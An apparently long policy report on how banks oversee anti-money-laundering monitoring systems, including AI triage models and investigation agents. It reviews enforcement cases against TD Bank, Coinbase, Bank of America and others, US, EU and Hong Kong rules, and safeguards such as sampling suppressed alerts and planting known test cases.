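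The fine also covered 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing in September 2021 to stop doing so. A control meant to keep out customers the bank had already expelled over financial crime concerns did not update properly, and 294 of them came back. Nobody had told the engineers responsible for changing the software about the restriction, so they could hardly have noticed that the system was breaking it.

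Sanctions screening is easier to test than a triage model because testers can check its alerts against the sanctions list. But a bank can count the alerts from either system, and a sudden drop should prompt someone to investigate.

### TD Bank's frozen rules

TD Bank's American business left far more activity unchecked than Starling did. In 2024 it agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with four US authorities (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that the Justice Department found the bank had left 92% of its transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, without automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024.

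FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives the most detailed account. TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department and neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. FinCEN found that the bank had installed its monitoring system in 2008 with some of the vendor's standard rules, without considering whether they suited its own products. The bank paused all changes to the rules while it upgraded the software from late 2016 to 2019, and again while it prepared to replace the software. It introduced none of the six new rules that staff proposed between 2017 and 2021. In 2011, managers had also "paused" a rule for large cash deposits by businesses. The pause lasted at least a decade, and as a result the bank missed more than 150 alerts about a single group of customers.

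Some of these gaps were well known inside the bank. Employees recognised by 2012 that the system did not monitor almost any domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. They proposed a rule to monitor these payments, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 again recorded that nobody was monitoring them, but later assessments wrongly listed them as covered. The system did monitor the small share of ACH payments that crossed borders, and the bank never tested which other transactions it monitored.

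TD's analysts could still recognise crime that the system missed. In May 2021, one analyst was investigating possible human trafficking that an employee had reported by hand. The analyst saw that many of the accounts used payment apps, including Zelle, and that no automated alert had flagged the activity. The analyst sent examples to a senior manager.

TD monitored Zelle with rules meant for wire transfers, one of which required at least two incoming transfers totalling $10,000 within five business days. Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer within those limits would have to use a whole month's allowance in a week to trigger the rule. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. Staff asked for new ones in October 2020, but the bank didn't introduce any until February 2023. In the meantime, managers called new rules "regrettable spend"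 unless they were absolutely required.

Branch employees reported suspicious cash deposits by members of a network that eventually moved more than $400 million through TD. A manager told them they didn't need to send more reports for six months because the bank was already investigating. When employees at some branches heard such instructions and saw the network keep depositing cash, they assumed the compliance team had approved the deposits.

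When the bank's staff proposed changes to the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only those that would reduce false positives or leave them unchanged, so staff could remove countries from monitoring but not add them. In 2017, a review of the bank's monitoring model had recommended considering true positives as well. A bank that judges an AI triage model mainly by how many false alarms it removes creates the same one-sided incentive.

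In 2023 TD also compared its old monitoring system with the planned replacement, the kind of side-by-side comparison that would help banks evaluate a new AI system. A senior manager responded, "WOW, there is a significant difference". According to one presentation, the new system would cover an additional $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Executives saw at least four such presentations between August 2023 and February 2024. The bank estimated that it would have to nearly triple its anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts, and did nothing to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gaps.

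Budget limits seem to explain much of this. The bank kept budgets level under what it called a "flat cost paradigm", and in 2018 it had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review. When a senior executive raised concerns, the global head of anti-money laundering responded partly by suggesting that analysts investigate less rigorously. As part of the settlement, FinCEN ordered an independent review to identify employees who had been involved in the failures or hadn't passed on what they knew.

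### Coinbase's outsourced reviews

While TD's main problem was the alerts its system never raised, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, had more alerts than its staff could read. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), from New York's financial regulator, describes a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts by the end of 2021, many of them months old. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level. The company had known about some of its compliance weaknesses since at least 2018.

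Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to clear the backlog. Its training wasn't suitable for so many people, it didn't properly track who attended, and at first it had no way to audit the contractors' quality control. By March 2022, its own reviewers had found serious problems with some of the work. In April, Coinbase told the regulator that it had resolved the backlog.

An audit firm then rechecked a sample of the work by three contractors, who had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the check. Of 186 sampled alerts of one type that one contractor had cleared, 96% failed. If the auditors drew that sample at random, the failure rate for all that contractor's alerts of that type was almost certainly above 90%. Coinbase decided to review all of the roughly 11,000 alerts this contractor had cleared, and later another contractor's 41,000. It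 didn't tell the regulator about any of this until July.

Rechecking a few dozen alerts in the first weeks would have exposed a failure rate that high. Coinbase instead measured progress by how many alerts remained, and the contractors were doing well by that measure. A bank that judges an investigation agent by how quickly it empties the queue could make the same mistake.

A contractor might have reached the right answer but skipped a required step, so an alert that failed the audit wasn't necessarily suspicious. The order doesn't include a count of the failed alerts that should have led to a report. According to the order, the activity that Coinbase initially missed because of the backlog included possible money laundering and drug trafficking.

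The contractors' clearances would also have been poor labels for training a triage model. There is no sign in the order that Coinbase used them this way, but a bank that trains a model on old alerts needs to know who closed them and how carefully.

Both Coinbase and TD had alert queues that triage models could have helped prioritise. If alerts have to wait for months, reviewers should at least see the most dangerous ones first.

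### The nearest case to AI triage

We found no enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 that penalises a firm for failing to oversee a machine-learning triage model or an investigation agent. One may still exist, since summaries of enforcement actions don't always include the kind of software a firm used.

The only action found that concerned machine learning is older, and the dispute was over whether a bank could use the technology at all. The Dutch central bank had stopped Bunq, an online bank, from using AI to monitor for money laundering. Bunq sued and won, according to AML Intelligence's *Dutch challenger bank bunq wins landmark case against DNB* (2022).

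The closest recent case is Bank of America's. In October 2026, US authorities imposed penalties of about $1.2 billion on the bank for failures in its monitoring and sanctions controls. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, and they describe its systems as following fixed rules that the bank's investigators had programmed. But two of those systems worked much like suppression.

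The first reused analysts' decisions. If an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. If she had wrongly decided that the Ali Hassan in a payment wasn't the one on the sanctions list, the system could release his later payments without human review.

The second used thresholds to decide which alerts became cases. In an earlier order, quoted in Vixio's *Latest Payments News*, the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, found a systemic failure to set these thresholds properly. Between 2019 and 2023, 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity that the system captured never reached an investigator, according to Crowley and Priamursky. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), from the same law firm, instead describes these percentages as potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed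 no report. It attributes the missing reports to both a shortage of investigators and systems that failed to open cases. On either description, the share missed was larger than the tenth of suspicious alerts that Eddin and colleagues' model would have set aside.

Bank of America's validation reports repeatedly identified poorly chosen risk weights and below-threshold activity that warranted a SAR, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). Yet when the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it lowered the weights overall and described the aim as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. For most of the period, it had no objective limit on that loss. Any bank that suppresses alerts accepts some loss, but it ought to decide how much before it sees how much work a stricter threshold would create.

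After the bank finally revised its settings, it found nearly 8,900 reports it had missed, covering about $4 billion in transactions, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). It expected the new settings to produce about 16,000 more investigations a month and to require 750 more employees, or roughly one investigation per added employee per working day.

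Bank of America's managers had repeated evidence that their monitoring system wasn't working. *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* (Jarvis, 2026) presents the case as a warning about relying too much on technology, which is only partly right because it suggests that the managers believed the system worked. Readable rules didn't protect this bank, though Crowley and Priamursky may be right that AI tools are riskier still because their reasoning is harder to validate. Sampling below the threshold works whether or not anyone can read the model, as long as the bank acts on the results.

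### Missing tests, too few staff and ignored warnings

The cases differ in what the firm didn't know, but people inside each firm could have found it.

| Firm | What it apparently didn't know | Who could have found out | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | How few names it screened, and that alerts had stopped | Anyone who entered a listed name or counted the alerts | Missing tests, ignored warnings |
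| TD Bank | How much of its activity the system never read | Staff who checked each payment type; analysts knew of several gaps | Too few staff, ignored warnings, missing tests |
| Coinbase | How badly contractors were reviewing alerts | Supervisors who rechecked a small sample early on | Too few trained staff, late checks |
| Bank of America | How many reports its thresholds were costing it | Its validators, who had already found some | Ignored warnings, too few staff |

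Several firms lacked expertise, but none of the published findings suggests deskilling, in which the people involved would have been better at the work before they used the software. TD put people with no anti-money laundering experience in charge of investigations and operations. At Bank of America, regulators found insufficient expertise among some compliance staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). Starling's managers and Coinbase's contractors also knew too little.

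TD had almost the opposite problem from AccComp, the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to do their work. TD's analysts could judge cases and notice what the system was missing, but they couldn't get the system fixed. Even excellent training would have helped little while managers refused to pay for more alerts.

Analysts' skill still matters. The analyst who spotted the Zelle problem was working on a case that came from an employee's report, not an automated alert. If a bank cuts its compliance team and the remaining analysts see only what an AI system sends them, fewer people will be able to notice such gaps.

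Warnings from regulators don't always work either. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS for Continued Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes a penalty that UBS's American brokerage received largely because it hadn't fixed a fault described in a 2018 order. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that the firm had left more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored.

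### Gaps in the enforcement record

Regulators investigate whether a firm broke the law, so they look for missing tests, backlogs and poor training. They don't test how well analysts handle cases unaided and compare the scores with earlier results. Lost skill could therefore have contributed to some of these failures without being mentioned in an enforcement order.

Jersey's regulator fined HSBC's branch on the island £2 million over failures between 2019 and 2023. The monitoring system did not always flag risky transactions, and staff did not always scrutinise the alerts it raised, according to Investment International's *Jersey regulator fines HSBC Bank £2m for failing to monitor transactions*. The published summary doesn't give the reason for the staff's lapses, so it is hard to tell whether they were rushed, badly trained, careless or out of practice.

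The record also includes only firms that failed and got caught. A bank whose analysts noticed a broken rule and fixed it the same week would have no reason to appear in it. Ignored warnings may be common in these cases partly because regulators punish them more severely than honest mistakes. The cases are good evidence of how oversight can fail, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

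Fixed rules and learned models can fail differently. Starling's error was complete and constant, so testing a single name would have revealed it. A triage model might catch most cases of a crime but miss one version of it, or get worse over several months, so a tester would need many more examples to notice.

Finally, enforcement is slow. The FCA took 14 months to close the Starling case, but the cases it closed in 2023/24 took 42 months on average. An investigation that opened in January 2027 and took the average time would end in mid-2030. Rory Doyle of Fenergo, a compliance software company, says that British fines in 2025 reflected problems that emerged during the pandemic (GARP, 2026). *US AML penalties fall despite firm regulatory expectations, Fenergo study shows* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Fenergo's annual study found US fines fell by 61% in 2025, largely because regulators had less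 capacity to enforce the rules. Banks began using investigation agents only in 2025, so the lack of a penalty over one is almost no evidence of how well banks supervise them.

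## What regulators require of firms that rely on triage models

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Hong Kong allow firms to triage alerts with AI, but they hold the firms responsible for the results. Their rules and guidance deal mainly with how a firm tests its model and who is accountable for it, and much less with the people who check its output. None of the texts discussed here explicitly requires a bank to find out whether its analysts can still judge an alert without the software.

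### American guidance on models

From 2011, American banks followed joint guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. A 2021 statement covered how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which together supervise most American banks at the federal level, replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The OCC calls the new guidance Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2.

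Regulators' guidance on model risk covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including models they buy. Validation includes comparing a model's output with actual outcomes. This is awkward for a triage model because the recorded outcomes are mostly analysts' decisions.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A triage model built from decision trees fits this definition. A fixed cash threshold generally doesn't, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules that don't rely on such theory. They also exclude generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. If a rule raises the restaurant owner's alert, a model scores it and an AI agent investigates it, the guidance covers only the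 scoring. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Even where the guidance applies, it isn't enforceable. In its news release, the OCC (2026) states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that criticism can still follow when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. A bank that shelves alerts and so fails to report suspicious activity may have broken the reporting law, regardless of the guidance on models. But an examiner would first have to discover that reports were missing. If testing were compulsory, she could object as soon as she saw that the bank had done none.

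The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". There was no sign of it by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published about its examinations of banks' information technology. The FDIC asks in that request how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments.

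Rules for purchased systems may also become looser. The agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, with comments due by 16 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), banks could accept some remaining risk where reducing it was impractical, and failing to follow the guidance would not by itself lead to supervisory action. A bank that buys a triage model would still have to comply with anti-money-laundering law but would have more freedom to decide how closely to examine the vendor.

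### The OCC's framework for AI agents

On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. The framework follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence", and it uses the term for ordinary software too.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the two kinds of human control that the framework distinguishes. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. FIS's agent works this way, since an analyst must confirm every closure. With a human on the loop, the system acts while someone monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank would be using this arrangement if its agent closed alerts and a supervisor watched the results.

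Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether the people overseeing high-consequence systems have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. The law firm warns that naming a human reviewer may not be enough. For example, an analyst who has the authority to reject a closure but only three minutes to check it may lack the practical ability to step in.

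The level of control examiners look for depends on the risk. The OCC's framework has four illustrative tiers and seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how autonomously the system acts. Examiners will probably look more closely at systems that release fraud holds, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

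An agent that closes money-laundering alerts is harder to place in a tier. Closing the restaurant's alert moves no money and does the owner no harm, and the bank can always reopen it, so the agent looks fairly safe on those factors. But the compliance consequences also count, and they could be serious because nobody has a reason to reopen an alert that looks resolved. An examiner who gave too much weight to reversibility could put the agent in too low a tier.

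Monitoring is one of two parts of the framework that could help reveal weak oversight. It may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm, such as closing a suspicious alert.

The other concerns what happens when a system fails. For more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend the system and keep working. A trial month without the software would probably have exposed the problem at AccComp, the accounting firm whose staff had come to depend on it. A bank whose fallback is manual investigation could check its analysts for the same problem, as long as it reviewed their decisions and not only whether they cleared the queue.

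But banks don't have to do any of this. Mayer Brown (2026), in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, calls the OCC's framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator and notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published their own framework in September. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group has set out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Federal examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). These questions may influence banks even without a binding rule, because banks want to be able to tell an examiner who checks their closed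 alerts.

### FinCEN's proposed rule

The binding American requirements come from anti-money-laundering law, which applies whether or not a bank uses AI. Firms must have internal controls, a compliance officer, ongoing staff training and independent testing of their programme. Since 2021, the law has also required that the duty to run the programme stay with people in the United States whom regulators can reach, as the FinCEN (2026) proposal explains. The law does not require a person to read every alert, and an AI agent can do much of the work, but people remain answerable for it.

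FinCEN's proposal, announced on 7 April 2026, keeps all four parts but would change how regulators judge them, by separating setting up a programme from running it. Once a bank has set up its programme properly, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, according to FinCEN's (2026) summary of the main changes. They would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some of these actions.

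*FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), an article on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, gives FinCEN's examples of a serious failure, including repeatedly failing to carry out controls for lack of resources and gaps in risk assessment that leave higher risks poorly covered. The staff shortages at TD Bank would probably still count. A gradual decline in analysts' judgement would be much harder to establish, especially at a bank that kept up its training and had no backlog.

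National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that independent tests under the proposal should use objective criteria, and that the compliance officer's own staff would generally not count as independent testers. This prevents a team from testing its own work. But the people best able to recognise a wrongly closed alert usually work for the compliance officer, so a bank may need outside investigators to recheck a sample of closed alerts.

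Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) reports that FinCEN also wants to ensure that examiners and auditors "do not substitute their subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable, risk-based programme. This protects banks from second-guessing over close calls. It could also make it easier for a bank to dismiss an auditor's objection that an agent closed the restaurant's alert too readily, since deciding whether an alert is suspicious always involves judgement. The auditor could better support the objection with a set of old cases whose answers several experts had agreed on.

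It is unclear whether examiners would give a bank credit for using an AI triage model well. FinCEN's summary doesn't mention AI, and Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists effective deployment of AI among the reforms that the proposal does not cover. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, and a colleague sent FinCEN a letter on 9 June urging it to adopt a final rule that fully empowers firms to use AI in this work. This suggests that they wanted clearer support than the proposal offered.

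FinCEN had not issued a final rule by 10 September 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a web seminar on how to prepare for one. The proposed rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued the final version, so banks would have until at least September 2027 to prepare.

### European law

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, which applies from 10 July 2027, has a more specific rule about human decisions. Article 76(5) allows firms to make decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions. The systems may use only data that the firm collected through its customer due diligence under the regulation. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer must be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns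 a report of suspicious activity.

Article 76(5) requires human intervention when a firm decides whether to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, whether to carry out a one-off transaction for someone who isn't a regular customer, or whether to increase or reduce its checks on a customer. The list doesn't include closing an alert or deciding whether to file a report. A person must therefore be involved if a model's score leads the bank to drop the restaurant owner as a customer, but the article doesn't appear to require anyone to look if an AI agent reads the same file and closes the alert. The bank must still meet its general duties to monitor customers and report suspicions.

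The right to challenge a decision has a similar limit, because complaints can help a bank find some of its model's false alarms but almost none of the crimes the model misses. An honest restaurant owner who loses his account can complain, and the bank may discover that its model misjudged him. But a launderer has no reason to complain when the agent closes an alert about him.

The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". The EU's data-protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 on automated decisions under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation. They said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. If courts read the new provision the same way, a bank would struggle to defend a reviewer who approves everything. But courts would still have to decide how to recognise a token review, since a low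 override rate alone wouldn't prove that a review was token.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, sets much more detailed duties for human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and monitoring for money laundering is not among them. The closest financial entry covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and it specifically excludes those that detect financial fraud. Some entries cover systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, but a bank that monitors its own customers to meet its legal duties isn't obviously acting on behalf of the police. The preamble says that even the public units that receive banks' reports should not count as law enforcement users when they analyse information as an administrative task.

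So most triage models and investigation agents probably fall outside the high-risk rules. But if a bank reused its money-laundering score to decide who gets a loan, the rules could apply to that system.

Unfortunately, the AI Act duties best suited to overseeing triage systems don't apply to them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires firms using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank could voluntarily adopt these standards for its triage system, but no supervisor could penalise it under the AI Act for not doing so.

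European regulators also can't simply insist that banks keep reviewing customers in the traditional way. In October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Dutch central bank's decisions, sided with Bunq over its use of data analysis and AI to check and monitor its customers. Dutch law set out what the checks had to achieve and left the method largely to banks. The central bank therefore had to show that Bunq's approach fell short, not just that it was unusual.

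The ruling gives banks some freedom to replace manual work, but it doesn't establish that AI does that work better or that nobody needs to check the results. It also interpreted Dutch law as it stood in 2022, and the EU regulation will replace much of that law in 2027.

### Hong Kong's expectations

Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement and anti-money-laundering work at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, writes in the foreword to its June 2026 paper that firms must be able to explain how their AI models operate, how they validate the results, and how they manage risks "such as bias, drift or over-reliance". Senior management and the board remain responsible.

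The paper also asks banks to monitor models for drift in real time, run scenario tests every year and have the board approve a statement of how much AI risk the bank will accept. But the OCC tells examiners that banks don't need a separate statement of that kind. Boards in Hong Kong should expect evidence that AI improves detection and speeds up investigations "without compromising judgement".

The HKMA is tracking each bank's progress and expects results over the next 24 months. This gives the paper some force, even though it reads more like encouragement than law. But the paper doesn't define what counts as managing over-reliance. One bank might test analysts with wrong recommendations, while another might add a warning to its training slides, and both could claim to be managing it. The annual scenario tests would be a natural place to include wrong recommendations, but a bank could also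 pass a scenario test that examined only the model.

### How the rules match oversight skill

The rules differ in how far they address each of the three parts of oversight skill.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Judging a case unaided | Knowing how the system fails | Authority and time to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, 2026 | Not enforceable by itself | Not among its main topics | Validation and monitoring of the model | Clear roles, but no stated workload |
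| OCC framework for agents | Not enforceable by itself | Possible fallback tests | Monitoring, including for rare failures | Authority and practical ability to intervene |
| US anti-money-laundering law | Binding, with changes proposed | Ongoing training | Independent testing of the programme | Lack of resources can be a serious failure under the proposal |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Binding from July 2027 | Implied by "meaningful" intervention | Not specified | Implied, but only for listed decisions |
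| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably don't apply | Competence and training | Understanding of limits and automation bias | Authority and support |
| HKMA paper | Supervisory expectation | AI must not compromise judgement | Explaining validation, drift and over-reliance | Board is responsible; analysts' time not specified |

The rules rely on training to keep analysts competent, and training is easy to document. But AccComp's accountants had training and still struggled to do the work without the software. A course attendance record doesn't show whether an analyst could recognise laundering in a file without the agent's summary.

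Regulators give more attention to knowledge of how a system fails, but the model's developers and validators can meet most of these requirements without involving analysts. The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied could have had excellent validation reports while its capacity planners didn't know what the scores meant. The OCC's question about whether reviewers have enough information comes closer to addressing this problem.

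These texts are least specific about time. None sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of alerts per analyst, and a universal limit would make little sense because some alerts take a minute and others take days. A regulator could instead ask banks how long their analysts spend on an alert before they confirm its closure, which investigation software usually records. A bank would find it difficult to justify an average of 20 seconds.

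### Lighter or stricter rules

People who favour lighter rules can point out that manual review is often poor, even when experienced staff do it. A rule that required a person to read every alert would make manual review harder to replace with something better. It could also lead reviewers to just click "confirm", since a bank could comply without giving them time to think.

Requiring manual review of every alert could even reduce detection. TD Bank avoided adding monitoring rules partly because more alerts would require more analysts. If every alert takes an analyst 20 minutes, a bank has a strong incentive to generate fewer alerts. A bank that can safely close easy alerts automatically has the capacity to monitor more of its customers' activity.

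Detailed guidance can have unintended effects as well. The agencies issued guidance on suppliers in 2023, and they say banks often treated it as prescriptive and applied heavy oversight to all suppliers regardless of risk. They also think it discouraged banks from working with newer firms. FinCEN makes a similar argument about alerts and reports, and wants banks to move resources from low-risk activity to serious threats.

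Those who want stricter rules can point to the enforcement cases, in which banks took years to act on warnings about their monitoring. A bank that ignores its own validators is unlikely to follow optional guidance. Customers and competitors can't pressure the bank to improve either, because they can't see which suspicious alerts it has closed.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to deal with many of the problems of AI agents on their own. The OCC has since given its examiners a framework, but no new power to demand tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She is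 concerned about cyberattacks rather than triage, but the same policies could stop an examiner from objecting to weak oversight of triage models before it causes a serious failure.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policies increasingly depend on human overseers, while AI agents' design makes oversight difficult and extended use weakens the skills it needs. This is a position paper, and the evidence on lost skill is less settled than they suggest, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies show. But if they are even partly right, a rule that only adds a human reviewer will give less protection each year. They want developers and the firms that use agents to share the work of making oversight possible, whereas most current rules place that work on the bank.

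The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the best objections to prescriptive rules are to rules about method. Requiring a person to read each alert would commit banks to one way of working. Regulators could instead require banks to measure how many suspicious alerts the whole system misses and whether reviewers notice its errors, which would leave banks free to use any mix of people and software. This requirement would also apply to banks that still review everything by hand, whose error rates are just as unknown.

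Under such a duty, experts would have to judge the test cases, small banks would struggle to assemble enough of them, and managers might train analysts just to pass the test. Regulators could limit the burden by starting with large banks that suppress alerts or let agents close them. Ordinary work is least likely to reveal mistakes at these banks, and their savings from automation could pay for the tests.

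## Ways to keep the ability to check the system

Banks can use several safeguards to keep people able to check a triage system, but hardly anyone has tested them on compliance teams. Banks already use below-threshold sampling. The best evidence is for planting known cases in the queue, though it comes from airports. Support for the other safeguards comes from short experiments, practice in other fields or expert advice. Some safeguards measure how often the system or its reviewers are wrong, and others mainly give analysts practice.

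### Sampling the shelved alerts

How many shelved alerts a bank needs to sample depends on how rare the suspicious ones are. In the 10,000-alert example, they make up 50 of 7,650, or about 0.65%. If p is that share, the chance that n random reviews include at least one suspicious alert is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the bank has to review about 460 alerts. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 153 hours, or 6% of the 2,550 hours the bank saved by shelving the alerts.

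The reviewer also has to recognise suspicious alerts when she sees them. If she recognises only half, the bank needs about 915 reviews, or 305 hours, for a 95% chance of catching one. Half is a reasonable guess because analysts in the 2022 fraud experiment caught about half the fraud, and suspicious alerts are much rarer in the shelved pile.

Finding a suspicious alert among those the model shelved shows only that the model misses some. If 460 reviews turn up three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of shelved alerts that are suspicious runs from 0.13% to 1.9%. The shelved alerts could therefore include between 10 and about 145 suspicious ones, and the model's recall could be anywhere from 76% to 98%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the share had doubled from one year to the next, the bank would need about 3,600 reviews a year, even if its reviewers never missed anything. If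 the true share were 3 in 460, a bank that checked only 50 shelved alerts would find nothing 72% of the time, so finding nothing in such a small sample is very weak evidence that the model misses few suspicious alerts.

The bank can find more suspicious alerts per review by looking just below the threshold. The Dutch Banking Association suggests this for models that generate alerts, because a random sample of all customers would have to be enormous. The bank then uses these borderline cases to estimate how much the model misses at lower scores. In the example, if half of the 50 suspicious alerts were in the highest-scoring tenth of the pile, 90 reviews there would give a 95% chance of including at least one. But the estimate assumes that risk falls steadily as scores fall. A model may give a new laundering scheme a very low score, so the bank also needs to review some alerts at random.

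When a reviewer finds a missed alert, she should record what kind of crime it suggests. According to the association, analysts have to judge this themselves, because they can tell little about the behaviour from such a low score. If most of the missed alerts involve the same scheme, it may be better for the bank to add a rule for that scheme than to lower the threshold for everything.

Dutch banks' compliance teams already randomly check alerts that their models close, and Bank of America's validators found below-threshold activity that the bank should have reported. Sampling can therefore reveal mistakes a model makes in real use. It is unknown whether sampling also maintains reviewers' skill, but it does show them the ordinary customers that triage removes from their queue. They may learn less if the bank treats the sample as a formality. The association notes that reviewers of sampled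 alerts often don't contact the customer, and then nobody asks the restaurant owner to explain his deposits.

### Planting cases with known answers

To measure how many suspicious alerts its reviewers look at and dismiss, a bank can plant cases whose answers it already knows. It can't learn this just by sampling shelved alerts.

Airports have planted test images for years. Their X-ray systems add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

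Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the period.

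An analyst who reviews 2,000 alerts a year, 1% of them planted, would see only 20. The reliability of a shorter or longer test follows from the Spearman–Brown formula,

r₂ = k·r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r₁],

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and k is the new length divided by the old one. If alerts behaved like X-ray images, 20 planted cases would give a reliability of 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation between analysts' scores would be chance. A bank should use a year of planted cases to judge the team and avoid ranking or punishing individuals on the results.

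The airport scores predicted how screeners performed in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79% on average) than of the planted ones, so planted cases probably make reviewers look better than they are.

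One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% where it had added the threat to a bag. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, they score higher without getting better at finding real threats.

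Scores can also stop being informative when the images are too easy. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years to more than 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They suggest replacing the easiest images.

A bank could make its planted alerts from old cases by changing the names, dates and amounts. It should copy the whole customer file, since a suspicious payment added to an empty account history would be easy to recognise as planted. The software would have to reveal that a case was planted before anyone contacted a customer or filed a report about it. Experts would also have to agree on the correct answers, which would probably be the largest cost. It is unclear whether any bank has tried this with compliance alerts.

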